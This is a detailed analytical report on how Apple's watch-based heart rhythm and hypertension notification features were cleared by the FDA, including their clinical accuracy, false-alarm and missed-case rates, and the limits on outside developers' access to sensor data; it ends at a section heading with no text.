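Comstock's *Scoop*, published by MobiHealthNews, uses emails obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to trace earlier meetings between Apple and FDA, from 2013 to 2016. Early discussions covered Apple's review of other developers' apps and FDA's rules for mobile medical software. In August 2015, Apple's vice president of medical technology, Mike O'Reilly, wrote to FDA's head of digital health with a question about "apps that provide a diagnosis". Apple executives met the FDA commissioner in February 2016. The two sides planned a meeting about cardiac devices for that July but cancelled it. *Scoop* quotes an Apple lawyer proposing a smaller discussion of how the company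 might engage with FDA in a "non-regulatory" way. FDA redacted much of the sensitive material, so the emails don't show whether the agency gave Apple any assurance about the two features.

*Apple Sets the Stage for FDA Regulation* (Mulero, 2018) quotes a joint statement in which Gottlieb and the head of FDA's device centre said that the agency had "worked closely with the company" during development and testing. Two weeks after the statement, Gottlieb wrote that early feedback and "modular" review could shorten the formal stage of review, though he did not say that FDA had reviewed Apple's requests in modules.

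Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who specialises in FDA law, said that in more than 30 years he had never heard of FDA speeding up a decision to match a company's launch date. He asked the agency to explain what it had done so that other companies could do the same. A critic quoted in Health Data Management's *FDA comes under fire for rapid Apple Watch approvals* complained of lacking "the resources and the clout" of a big company.

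The pre-submissions, which any company can request, explain the short reviews better than Apple being one of the nine companies in FDA's pilot for "pre-certified" software developers. Some people suspected that the pilot had helped Apple, but Thompson knew only of discussions about how to design that programme. The pre-submissions don't explain why both decisions came the day before the launch.

### The substantial equivalence test

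To be cleared on the basis of a predicate, such as one of these two features, a device has to pass a test set out in section 513(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it doesn't, the comparison ends there and the device stays in class III.
2. If the technology is also the same, the two devices are substantially equivalent.
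3. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness.
4. The maker must then provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A question is new if it differs in kind from those that FDA had to answer about the predicate. Any disease-detection software can miss cases, so asking how many a classifier misses isn't a new question when the classifier uses another sensor, though the manufacturer has to answer it again. If the software also adjusted the user's medication, FDA would have to ask a new question, whether it could cause an overdose.

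The first step depends on the difference between intended use and indications for use. The intended use is the device's general purpose, while the indications state which condition the device addresses, in whom, and under what circumstances. Two devices can have different indications and still share an intended use, so the outcome may depend on how broadly FDA describes the purpose. For example, classifiers for two different heart diseases have different purposes if the description names the disease, but the same purpose if it is "to suggest that someone may need a cardiac check-up".

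### Comparing HTNF with a hospital heart test

For HTNF, Apple looked for a predicate instead of requesting another new class. A hypertension warning would probably have failed the first step with IRNF as the predicate, because FDA defined IRNF's class as software that provides information for identifying irregular heart rhythms. This is despite both features using the same sensor, running in the background and notifying the same kind of user.

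Apple chose Viz HCM, a Viz.ai product that looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), a thickening of the heart muscle. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* describes the class the agency created for it, "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". Products in this class identify a single condition from non-invasive measurements and suggest how likely it is, so that a doctor can follow up.

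The summary of Apple's submission that FDA published lists these differences:

| | HTNF | Viz HCM |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Hypertension | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy |
| People assessed | Aged 22 or over, with no hypertension diagnosis, not pregnant | Aged 18 or over, with no implanted pacemaker |
| User | The wearer, over the counter | A clinician, by prescription |
| Setting | Home | Clinic or hospital |
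| Input | PPG from a watch | 12-lead ECG |
| Operation | In the background, over 30 days | On demand |
| Output | A notification if it finds a pattern | Signs of HCM, with the ECG analysis |

Apple argued that the two products nevertheless have the same intended use. Both are software that uses a non-invasive signal to suggest that someone may have a specific cardiovascular disease, and both rely on further tests for the diagnosis. On this view, the differences in disease, age limit and type of user are only differences in indications.

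Apple's summary is inconsistent about technology. It first states that the products have the same technological characteristics, then lists the type of signal and the passive operation as differences. The inconsistency doesn't affect the result, because the equivalence test allows different technology. Apple argued that the differences raised no new questions, that the class's special controls were a proper way to evaluate them, and that HTNF had passed its tests. FDA agreed that the products were equivalent, but its clearance letter doesn't give its reasons.

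In its definition of the class, FDA wrote that the software identifies a condition "as part of routine medical care". That phrase describes a hospital ECG well but fits HTNF badly, because the watch checks its wearer at home. Apple left the phrase out of its comparison, and FDA's later definition of hypertension software does not include it either. FDA evidently did not consider the phrase a barrier.

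Home use arguably raises a new question about how people without medical training interpret months without a notification, which can mean either that there was no pattern or that the watch had too little data. FDA would have had to consider this for the watch but not for Viz HCM, because a clinician who runs Viz HCM asks for an analysis and receives one. The counterargument is that FDA had already listed over-reliance on the output as a risk for the class, so lay use increases an existing risk without creating a new one. That position is reasonable, but it depends on how "new" is interpreted.

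FDA took 202 days to clear HTNF, six to seven times as long as it took to decide each of the 2018 requests, so using a predicate is not always faster. The 202 days run from receipt to decision and include any time FDA spent waiting for Apple. FDA also had to review Apple's plan for later changes to the feature.

On 12 September 2025, the day after clearance, FDA reissued its letter without reviewing the submission again. It replaced the summary with the correct version and changed HTNF's product code, the three-letter label FDA uses to group similar devices. HTNF moved from QXO, Viz HCM's code, to SFR, a new code for hypertension software. It stayed in the same device class and must still meet the special controls written for Viz HCM. Another company can now use HTNF as a predicate.

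### Why the watch notifies instead of diagnosing

The features that came from Apple's talks with FDA do not claim to diagnose anything. The ECG app's results are for "informational use only", and under FDA's indications, users should not act on them clinically without consulting a professional. Under IRNF's listed limitations, its notifications are "potential findings, not a complete diagnosis". HTNF identifies patterns "suggestive of hypertension", and its indications exclude using it to replace traditional diagnosis, track the effect of treatment or monitor blood pressure.

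This wording determines which class the software belongs to. FDA defined both 2018 classes as devices "not intended to provide a diagnosis", and Viz HCM's class as software whose results are a basis for further testing. If Apple claimed that HTNF diagnosed hypertension, the feature would no longer fit its class or share its predicate's intended use. Apple would then need a different predicate, a new De Novo request or premarket approval. It would also need much stronger evidence than HTNF's results provide.

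In the WHOOP case, FDA rejected the use of a disclaimer to exempt a blood pressure feature from device regulation. Apple, by contrast, accepts that its features are devices, and its disclaimers state the limits of what FDA cleared. Apple can't start promoting HTNF to pregnant women or to people who want to check whether their medication is working, because a major change in intended use requires a new submission. Apple's AFib History feature, for people already diagnosed with AFib, likewise went through its own 510(k).

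IRNF's indications also state that the absence of a notification is not meant to indicate that "no disease process is present", and HTNF's carry a similar warning about hypertension. One of the special controls for HTNF's class requires this kind of warning, in labelling that tells users not to skip follow-up just because the software found nothing.

It is harder to establish whether users absorb this warning. In Apple's 2018 usability study of IRNF, 36 of 37 participants indicated that the lack of a notification would not affect their medical decisions. They had gone through the setup screens about an hour earlier, in a simulated home. The study shows that people could understand the warning, but it did not test whether they would remember it after wearing a watch for a year without a notification.

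### Drift from one predicate to the next

Critics of the 510(k) route argue that a chain of predicates can end far from the device that FDA first reviewed. One maker might change the disease, another might use that product as a predicate and change the sensor, and a third might move the test from the clinic to the home. Each device may be close enough to the one before, but nobody has to compare the last with the first. HTNF changed the disease, the sensor and the setting in one step rather than through a chain of predicates.

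The class that FDA created for Viz HCM has grown quickly. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists 12 devices in it under seven product codes. Five of them detect reduced ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. Others cover coronary artery disease, pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) and cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. One predicts the risk of AFib. FDA's definition excludes software that identifies or detects arrhythmias, but FDA presumably regards predicting an arrhythmia as different from detecting one.

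FDA's definitions of these products are often identical except for the name of the disease. The entries in FDA's *Product Classification* for software that detects coronary artery disease, hypertension and aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) all follow the same wording. The list of codes doesn't show which predicate each maker used or how well each product works. It is evidence that the class has become broad, which makes it easier to compare a new product with a dissimilar predicate, but not that patients have been harmed.

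The main reply to the criticism is that special controls belong to the class and apply in full to every device in it, however long the chain of predicates. A device that doesn't meet them falls back into class III. The controls for HTNF's class are more detailed than those of 2018:

- The maker has to test the software clinically on real-world data from a representative population, independent of the data used to develop it.
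- The test data must come from at least three geographically diverse sites, separate from the training sites.
- The maker must report results for relevant demographic groups and for different sensor hardware.
- The intended users must take part in an assessment of whether people misinterpret the output.

Apple had to test HTNF on people wearing the watch and check that users without medical training understood the notifications. It could not rely on Viz HCM's results or on a usability study of hospital clinicians. These requirements answer the most serious version of the criticism, that a maker could sell an untested classifier because it resembled a tested one.

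The controls set no minimum sensitivity, and the maker has to justify its performance goals "in the context of risks associated with follow-up testing". That wording mainly addresses the burden of false warnings and gives less weight to missed cases. HTNF's sensitivity is 41.2% and Viz HCM's is 68.4%, but the figures can't be compared directly because they concern different diseases. The usability control is also less specific than the one for IRNF's class, which requires makers to show that users understand when to seek medical care. That requirement does not formally apply to HTNF, an over-the-counter product, because its class was designed around a prescription one.

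The controls also don't carry over FDA's original judgement of benefit and risk. FDA was willing to accept that most of Viz HCM's positive results would be false, because HCM is uncommon and hard to diagnose and follow-up tests carry little risk. Hypertension is common, and anyone with a cuff can check for it, so a false warning is easier to resolve but finding a case is less valuable. In a De Novo review, FDA would have published how it weighed these points for a hypertension feature. The published record of HTNF's clearance contains Apple's summary and a letter in which FDA agrees with the result.

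## Proving performance in a clinical study

FDA's special controls require a clinical test of each watch classifier but set no minimum accuracy. Apple chooses the study design and the goals, and FDA decides whether the results are good enough. The same software can score well or badly depending on whom the study enrols and how it treats incomplete recordings.

### Where to draw the line and whom to enrol

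Accuracy studies for AFib use an ECG as the reference, which shows the heart's rhythm directly. Hypertension has no clear boundary, because blood pressure varies continuously, so doctors have to pick a cut-off. Apple used the American Heart Association's cut-off, an average of at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic, in millimetres of mercury. Participants who reached 135 or 85 had stage 2 hypertension, and the others who met the cut-off had stage 1.

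A different cut-off for hypertension would have changed the results, even with the same notifications. Apple reports that HTNF flagged 90 of the 304 people in stage 1 (29.6%) and 151 of the 281 in stage 2 (53.7%). If the study had counted only stage 2 as hypertension, sensitivity would have been 53.7% instead of 41.2%. But the 90 people flagged in stage 1 would have been false alarms, so specificity would have fallen from 92.3% to about 88% and PPV from 70.9% to 44.4%. Comparisons between HTNF and a rival, such as the smartwatch system in Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* (November 2026), therefore need to use the same cut-off for both.

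A study's results also depend on its mix of participants. Among the people with hypertension in Apple's study, stage 1 and stage 2 were almost equally common. If 70% of them had been in stage 1, overall sensitivity would have been about 37%. Apple recruited one cohort with no known risk factors and another at higher risk because of past blood pressure readings or other factors. Recruiting people at higher risk gives a study more cases, which makes its estimate of sensitivity more precise, but the share of participants with the disease then depends partly on how they were recruited.

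The maker also has to fix the classifier's threshold before the study begins. Apple chose HTNF's threshold using its development data. If it had picked the threshold that worked best for the final study's participants, the threshold would have partly reflected chance characteristics of that group, and the feature would probably have done worse in other people. Similarly, makers set performance goals in advance so that they can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

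### The heart rhythm studies

Apple's 2018 study of the ECG app enrolled 602 people at five sites, about half of whom were in AFib at the time. Staff coached each participant on posture and grip, then recorded the watch's ECG and a standard 12-lead ECG simultaneously. Three cardiologists classified the recordings. The goals were 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity, and the app reached 98.3% and 99.6%, according to the FDA review that Innolitics reproduces.

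Those percentages cover only the recordings in which the app identified a rhythm. It returned no classification for 68 of 556, or about one in eight. When FDA included these, someone in AFib had an 85.2% chance of getting an AFib result. This lower figure describes a single attempt, and a wearer can repeat an inconclusive recording. The participants were fairly easy to classify, because 93% of the AFib group had persistent or permanent AFib.

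The original IRNF study enrolled only people whom the feature had already notified, and had them wear an ECG patch for about a week. This design measures how often a notification is right, but not how many cases the feature misses. The analysis of 226 people, also available from Innolitics, found AFib in 66.6% of the tachograms that the software had labelled irregular. That was below the goal, which FDA redacted. While wearing the patch, 57 people received another notification, and 45 of them (78.9%) were in AFib at the time. Of all 226 people, 41.6% had AFib at some point during the week. The others' first notifications were not necessarily false, because AFib can come and go.

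These participants came from the Apple Heart Study, which Apple ran with Stanford. MacRumors' *Stanford Medicine Publishes Results of Apple Heart Study* (2019) reported that 2,161 of the study's 419,297 participants (0.52%) received a notification over 117 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Apple Watch can detect irregular heart rate, but more research needed* reported that 84% of the wearers notified were in AFib, but that figure covers only later notifications that arrived while the wearer had a patch on.

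Apple could finally estimate both sensitivity and specificity for the 2021 version of IRNF. It enrolled 573 people, some with diagnosed AFib and some with no known history, who wore a watch and an ECG patch for up to 13 days. The main analysis included 432 of them. The patch showed AFib in 140, and IRNF correctly notified 124 of these, a sensitivity of 88.6%. Of the 292 without AFib, 290 received no notification, a specificity of 99.3%. The other 141 participants, about a quarter of those enrolled, did not complete the study or contributed only to secondary analyses, according to the summary on Innolitics.

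The specificity estimate is uncertain because there were only two false alarms. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts, meaning the range of true values reasonably compatible with them, extends down to a specificity of about 97.5%, so the false alarm rate could be more than three times the observed 0.7%. The Apple Heart Study is somewhat reassuring because only 0.52% of its participants received any notification, true or false, although they used the older algorithm.

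The measured sensitivity may be higher than it would be among the people IRNF is meant for, because the study included people already diagnosed with AFib, whose episodes may well have been longer or more frequent. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses a trial of two smartwatches in patients who had recently had a stroke. In that trial, sensitivity depended largely on how long the AFib episodes lasted and how long the patients wore the watch.

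### The hypertension study

For HTNF's main study, Apple enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. They had to wear the watch for at least 12 hours a day for 30 days and measure their blood pressure at home with an upper-arm cuff, twice each morning and twice each night. A full month gives 120 readings, so their average is a much steadier reference than a single clinic reading.

The main analysis included the 1,863 people with at least 15 days of usable data. Sensitivity was 41.2% (95% confidence interval 37.2% to 45.3%), and specificity was 92.3% (90.6% to 93.7%). FDA reports that both results exceeded Apple's goals but doesn't give the goals. The *Review Summary* (2026) from PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator, lists them as 30% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity.

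HTNF could therefore have missed almost seven in ten people with hypertension and still passed. It met the sensitivity goal easily, but the lower end of the interval for specificity was only just above the 90% goal. About eight more false alarms among the 1,278 people without hypertension would have brought the lower end down to 90%.

More than half of the 99 false alarms went to people with "elevated" blood pressure, which is close to the cut-off (systolic from 120 to just under 130, with normal diastolic pressure). HTNF flagged 53 of these 308 people, but only 46 of the 970 with normal pressure. Apple argues that people with elevated pressure can benefit from a warning because they may talk to a doctor or change their habits. That is reasonable, although these people get a notification that they may have hypertension when they don't.

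Performance also varied with age and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Apple and the FDA report these differences as ratios, adjusted for age, sex, BMI, race and blood pressure. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the first group had lower sensitivity or specificity. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Groups compared | Ratio of sensitivities | Ratio of specificities |
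|---|---|---|
| Under 60 / 60 and over | 0.69 (0.55–0.85) | 1.09 (1.04–1.15) |
| BMI up to 30 / over 30 | 0.67 (0.55–0.81) | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) |
| Hispanic / not Hispanic | 1.41 (1.07–1.88) | 1.02 (0.97–1.06) |
| Not Asian / Asian | 1.42 (0.86–2.35) | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Lighter skin / darkest skin | 1.11 (0.84–1.47) | 0.98 (0.93–1.02) |

After adjustment, HTNF was 31% less likely to flag a person with hypertension if they were under 60, and 33% less likely if their BMI was 30 or lower. It also gave these groups fewer false alarms. Apple suggests that older and heavier people may have more advanced disease or higher-risk blood vessels. Alternatively, the model may partly detect the effects of age and weight on the pulse wave, which would raise older and heavier people's scores whether or not they have hypertension. The published ratios fit both explanations. FDA's summary describes the difference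 as clinically acceptable because older and heavier people are at higher risk.

Apple's conclusion about Asian participants is harder to accept. Apple describes their results as "on par" with those of other participants after adjustment, but the adjusted ratio of 1.42 means sensitivity was about 30% lower in the Asian group. The interval includes 1, so the difference may be due to chance, but it also includes values that would put sensitivity at less than half that of other participants. The study had too few Asian participants with hypertension to settle the question. Sensitivity was higher in Hispanic participants, with an interval that excludes 1, and neither Apple's paper nor FDA's summary explains why.

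All these results describe the release that Apple tested for its 2025 submissions. In September 2026, Health Canada added new identifiers for the iPhone and watch apps to the feature's existing licence, as Quintet (2026) reported in *Apple Watch Hypertension Feature Gets Updated Health Canada Approval*. The new identifiers suggest new versions of the apps, but they don't show whether the model changed.

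### People with too little data

Some participants wore the watch but gave it too little usable data for a result. Japan's review includes a table that counts them separately.

| | Hypertension by cuff | No hypertension by cuff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified | 243 | 100 | 343 |
| Not notified | 331 | 1,185 | 1,516 |
| Insufficient data | 15 | 68 | 83 |
| Total | 589 | 1,353 | 1,942 |

Apple handled participants with insufficient data in the less favourable way when calculating both sensitivity and specificity. For sensitivity, it counted the 15 with hypertension as missed cases, which gives 243 of 589, or 41.3%. Excluding them would give 42.3%. For specificity, it excluded the 68 without hypertension, which gives 1,185 of 1,285, or 92.2%. HTNF can't send a false alarm to someone with too little data, so Apple could have counted these 68 as correct results and reported 92.6%.

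Japan's two calculations cover 1,874 people, while FDA's cover 1,863. Neither agency's document explains the difference, but it hardly matters because the percentages are almost the same.

The participants Apple left out of the analysis entirely are a bigger concern. It excluded 366 of the 2,229 because they had too little watch or cuff data or had seriously departed from the protocol. Black participants made up 20.4% of those enrolled but 17.2% of those analysed. These percentages imply that Apple excluded about 30% of Black participants and 13% of everyone else. The share of people with the darkest skin tones also fell, from 15.1% to 12.2%.

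Apple does not break down the reasons for exclusion by group. The watch may have collected less usable PPG from darker skin, which absorbs more of the green light, or more participants with darker skin may have stopped taking cuff readings. If the watch was the cause, the skin-tone ratio above would miss part of the problem, because it compares only people who produced enough data. The demographic table also contains at least one error. It lists women as 43.1% of those enrolled and 54.5% of those analysed, which would mean Apple analysed more women than it enrolled. The other percentages may be wrong too.

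### What an alert or its absence means

A wearer needs to know how likely they are to have hypertension if the watch alerts them, and if it doesn't. Jordana Cohen and colleagues estimated both probabilities for Americans in a February 2026 research letter in the medical journal JAMA. They combined Apple's accuracy figures with data from a national health survey and included only people eligible to use HTNF.

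The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds. The odds of having a disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. To update the odds after a test result, multiply them by the result's likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common that result is in people with the disease than in people without it:

- For an alert, the ratio is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), or 0.412 ÷ 0.077, which is about 5.35.
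- For no alert, it is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, or 0.588 ÷ 0.923, which is about 0.64.

University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* gives a 14% probability that an eligible adult under 30 has undiagnosed high blood pressure before any alert. This equals odds of 0.163 (0.14 ÷ 0.86). An alert multiplies the odds by 5.35 to give 0.87, which is a probability of 47%. For people aged 60 and over, an alert raises the odds from 0.82 to 4.4 and the probability from 45% to 81%.

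The same figures give these expected results for 1,000 people in each group after one 30-day window:

| | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Alerted, with hypertension | 58 | 185 |
| Alerted, without hypertension | 66 | 42 |
| Not alerted, with hypertension | 82 | 265 |
| Not alerted, without hypertension | 794 | 508 |
| Probability of hypertension after an alert | 47% | 81% |
| Probability of hypertension after no alert | 9% | 34% |

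Among younger adults, 47% of alerts would be correct and slightly more than half would be false. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 39% to 56% for the 47% figure. If younger adults get no alert, their probability of hypertension falls from 14% to about 9% (Cohen and colleagues report 10%, probably because they started from an unrounded figure). In the older group, one in three people without an alert would have hypertension, which is more than twice the rate among eligible people under 30 who have never worn the watch.

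HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension* gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 69.1% for the whole eligible population, close to the 70.9% in Apple's study. That implies about 30% of eligible adults have hypertension, so Apple's PPV is realistic for the country as a whole even though its study recruited people at higher risk. PPV among actual users could be lower if Apple Watch owners are younger than the average adult.

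These calculations use the same sensitivity and specificity at every age, although Apple's results differ by age. Suppose HTNF has 55% sensitivity and 86% specificity in people aged 60 and over, and 38% and 93.7% in younger people, which would match the adjusted ratios. An older person's probability of hypertension would then rise to 76% instead of 81% after an alert, and fall to 30% instead of 34% without one. For someone under 30, it would be about 50% after an alert and 10% without one. The differences are modest, and an older person without an alert would still have a high risk.

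### Testing the same person repeatedly

HTNF gives a new result every 30 days, and each result is another chance of a false alarm for someone without hypertension. If false alarms were independent from one 30-day window to the next, about 62% of people without hypertension (0.923⁶) would have none after six windows, and more than a third would have at least one.

Apple measured false alarms over repeated use in a two-year study with six separate 30-day windows. FDA's summary reports that 86.4% of the 187 people without hypertension had no false alarm in any window, after adjustment to match the main study's demographics. The confidence interval was 80.2% to 92.5%, far above the 62% expected if errors in different windows were independent. Among the 121 people with normal blood pressure, the figure was 92.5%, compared with 75% under the same assumption.

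The errors are therefore not independent. Most people who got a false alarm had one in the first month, and the number getting their first one tended to fall over time. The obvious explanation is that some people's pulse waves resemble hypertension month after month, because their blood pressure is near the cut-off or because of a lasting feature of their blood vessels. If the same 7.7% of people got every false alarm, the share with none would stay at 92.3% however many times they were tested. The observed 86.4% is much closer to that than to the 62% expected if errors were independent. Even so, 13.6% of people without hypertension had at least one false alarm over six windows, nearly twice the rate for a single month.

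HTNF probably also tends to miss the same people repeatedly, so six months without an alert is weaker evidence than six independent negative tests. If misses were independent, HTNF would catch about 96% of people with hypertension over six windows, and the probability of hypertension for someone over 60 who got no alert would fall from 45% to about 5%. If HTNF missed the same people every time, the probability would stay at 34%, as after a single month. The true figure is probably in between, but FDA's summary gives no sensitivity over six windows.

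IRNF's confirmation cycle uses repeated tests to reduce false alarms. The original version notified the wearer when five of six sequential tachograms were irregular within 48 hours. If each test has a probability *p* of being positive and the results are independent, the chance that at least five of six are positive is 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶. If *p* is HTNF's monthly false alarm rate of 7.7%, this chance is about one in 66,000, but the same rule would reduce HTNF's sensitivity from 41.2% to under 5%.

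The five-of-six rule works better for AFib because a classifier can recognise the rhythm reliably while an episode lasts. If the classifier correctly labelled 95% of tachograms during AFib, the rule would detect about 97% of episodes long enough to supply six tachograms.

The rule reduced false alarms much less than the formula predicts. In the original IRNF study, AFib was present in 66.6% of irregular tachograms and in 78.9% of notifications. If the errors had been independent, the second figure would have been close to 100%. It was lower because, as the patch showed, 11 of the 12 people whose notifications did not coincide with AFib had another clinically relevant rhythm disorder, which could make several tachograms in a row irregular.

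Frequent testing can produce many alerts. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* followed 3,820 people in Japan with hypertension who used a home ECG monitor for three months. The monitor gave 1,700 of them at least one "possible AF" alert, but doctors who reviewed the recordings confirmed AFib in only 220. This was a different device, and its users took their own readings, so the result doesn't measure IRNF's accuracy. But it shows that the false alarm rate per test can be a poor guide to how many users will eventually get a false alarm.

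### Cases found and false reassurance

Apple expected HTNF to notify more than a million people with undiagnosed hypertension in its first year, according to Diagnostics World's *Apple Watch Receives FDA Clearance for Hypertension Notifications* (2025). At the single-month rates, there would be about 450,000 false alerts and 1.4 million missed cases for every million correct alerts.

A false alarm may cause some worry and the expense of a blood pressure cuff, but it is unlikely to lead to treatment if the wearer discusses the cuff readings with a health professional, as Apple advises.

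Missed cases are the main objection to the feature. An editorial on the JAMA letter, quoted in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert*, described HTNF as "not suitable for large-scale, reliable hypertension screening", because a screening test should be good at ruling a disease out. Apple answers that HTNF isn't a screening test. It runs in the background for people who may not be checking their blood pressure at all, and Apple reminds them during setup that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification. Japan's regulator wanted more than this, and approved the feature on condition that Apple work with medical societies to make sure users and health professionals understand it.

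Which side is right depends on what people do when they get no alert. If a wearer would never have had their blood pressure checked, HTNF can only help, because a missed case leaves them no worse off. But the feature does harm when someone skips a check because the watch hasn't warned them. US guidelines recommend a check every three to five years for adults under 40 without other risk factors, and every year from 40. A true alert could bring a younger person's diagnosis forward by years, but would save months at most for an older person who has their annual check. Skipping that annual check would be a serious mistake, because HTNF often misses hypertension. The case for the feature is therefore strongest for people who don't get regular checks, whatever their age.

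Accuracy studies can't show how people will behave, so this question needs a randomised trial. The best recent example is EQUAL, a Dutch trial of AFib detection that Van Steijn and colleagues (2026) reported in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*. It enrolled 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke and no history of AFib. For six months, half received standard care and the other half wore an Apple Watch for at least 12 hours a day. Doctors found new AFib in 9.6% of the watch group (roughly 21 people) and 2.3% of the other group (roughly 5). The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of diagnosis over time, was 4.40. Its confidence interval ran from 1.66 to 11.66, so the watch clearly increased detection, but by an uncertain amount.

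TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that 57.1% of the AFib episodes in the watch group caused no symptoms, so standard care might have missed them for a long time. But EQUAL tested the watch together with remote ECG review within 24 hours (epocrates, *Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial*, 2026), which someone who buys a watch in a shop doesn't get.

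Finding more AFib may not prevent more strokes. Doctors often prescribe anticoagulants for AFib to prevent clots, but these drugs can cause bleeding, and brief episodes without symptoms may carry less risk than the AFib that doctors usually treat. EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, an appraisal of the trial, describes the clinical usefulness of smartwatch detection as unclear. Testing whether detection reduces strokes requires a much larger trial. Heartline, which enrolled more than 34,000 older Americans, compared an iPhone health programme with the same programme plus an Apple Watch with IRNF turned on. Its investigators designed it to measure clinical outcomes as well as diagnoses, and planned to present the results in March 2026.

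No comparable trial of HTNF appears to have been published. The JAMA analysis estimates how many people would get right and wrong results, but it can't show whether they would then see a doctor or lower their blood pressure. Detection alone may achieve little. According to Lin, nearly 80% of US adults with hypertension have readings above 130/80, and fewer than 40% of that group take medication for it. A trial of HTNF would need to follow people who got no alert as closely as those who did, and compare how often they had their blood pressure checked with how often people without a watch did.

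## Building on the watch's sensors and operating system

HTNF's accuracy depends on the watch's optical sensor and operating system, watchOS, as well as on the classifier. FDA's clearance covers only the HTNF software. Apple controls the sensor and watchOS, so it can test its own classifiers before changing either. An outside company with an app on the watch lacks that control and may discover a change only when its app starts giving different results.

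### Clearing software without clearing the watch

A general-purpose computing platform is a product, such as a phone or a watch, that runs many kinds of software and isn't sold as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, FDA can't regulate non-medical software as a device just because it shares a product with medical software. But when FDA reviews the medical software, it may assess how the non-medical software affects it. FDA's guidance on this rule, *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), extends the approach to hardware. For a watch classifier, the "other functions" FDA may assess include the sensor, the processor and watchOS.

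The maker must determine whether any of these functions could affect the classifier's safety or effectiveness, and whether the effect could be harmful. FDA suggests checking, for example, whether another function supplies data for a critical calculation or competes for the same memory. A watch classifier always depends on the platform's sensors for its input.

If an effect could be harmful, FDA expects the submission to include an analysis of the hazard, the maker's precautions and relevant test results. The maker can leave out a beneficial effect unless the labelling mentions it. It must document every assessment, even one that found no effect, and FDA can ask for the records during an inspection.

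FDA also recommends separating the medical function from everything else as far as possible, for instance by partitioning code and data. This can stop a fault in another app from corrupting the classifier's memory, but it can't protect the classifier from a change in its input.

One of FDA's examples is a phone app that looks for skin cancer in photos of moles. The phone's camera might take pictures that are too poor to analyse, so the app's maker has to show through testing that the camera and processor are adequate, and specify what the app needs. FDA evaluates the test results but not the phone itself, and the app's maker doesn't have to test the phone's electrical safety.

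Apple followed this guidance for HTNF. In the summary that FDA published, Apple states that it assessed the watch's impact on the feature and found it acceptable, but gives no results. According to the summary, HTNF receives both PPG and "qualification information" from the watch platform and scores only the PPG segments that qualify. If a watchOS update changed how the platform produced that information, different segments could reach the model even though Apple hadn't changed the cleared software.

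The special controls for IRNF's class require the maker to state in the labelling which hardware and operating system the software needs. Apple's 2023 summary for IRNF, which Innolitics reproduces, lists the Series 3 to 8, the SE and the Ultra. HTNF's summary refers only to "compatible" watches, and Apple has a procedure for telling users about compatibility when it changes the feature. A list of models excludes new hardware until the maker adds it. An operating system requirement that sets only a minimum version offers less protection, because it includes future versions that nobody has tested.

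### Heart data available to outside apps

Apple stores the watch's heart data in a database called HealthKit, which other companies' apps can read under licence. *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Judge Friedland, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, describes two ways for apps to get this data. One gives them the tachograms that the watch records when the wearer is still, and the other gives them the average heart rate that the watch calculates about every five seconds in Workout Mode.

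Raw PPG is available only through SensorKit, a separate Apple framework for research. According to Apple's *photoplethysmogram* page, an app must give a reason for recording PPG and hold an entitlement, a special permission from Apple. Avicenna's *SensorKit* guide, written for users of its research software, says that Apple grants access only for research and reviews each study separately. Researchers apply by sending Apple a proposal, according to *Getting Started, Development*. Apple's overview of SensorKit also lists ECG samples and wrist temperatures during sleep.

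| | Outside app on general sale | Apple's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Tachograms | Yes, when the watch records them | IRNF uses them |
| Heart rate | Yes, about every five seconds in Workout Mode | Yes |
| ECG | Yes, after the wearer records one | The ECG app records and classifies it |
| Raw PPG | No, approved research only | HTNF analyses 60-second segments |
| Background recording schedule | Cannot change it | Apple sets it |

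A company could therefore train a hypertension classifier on PPG from an approved study, but it couldn't sell a watch app that relied on SensorKit. Heart rates and beat intervals leave out the shape of the pulse wave, which contains much of the information about the blood vessels. An outside developer has a much better chance of matching IRNF, because its app can read the same tachograms IRNF uses.

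Access to ECGs has allowed outside companies to compete with Apple's classifier. *FDA Clears AI to Fix Wearable ECG Flaws* (Yesil, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the FDA had cleared software from PulseAI, a Belfast company, to analyse ECGs from compatible consumer wearables. In a study, the software produced 92% fewer inconclusive readings than Apple's algorithm and detected more AFib.

Background monitoring is harder because watchOS normally suspends an app when the wearer isn't using it, and wakes it only for short tasks. The app can then read whatever data the watch has stored, but it can't make the watch record tachograms more often. An app that needs frequent readings can start Workout Mode, but this keeps the sensor running and uses more battery, so it suits a run better than months of monitoring. IRNF and HTNF don't need this workaround because Apple built their sampling into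 the watch.

### App Store rules for medical apps

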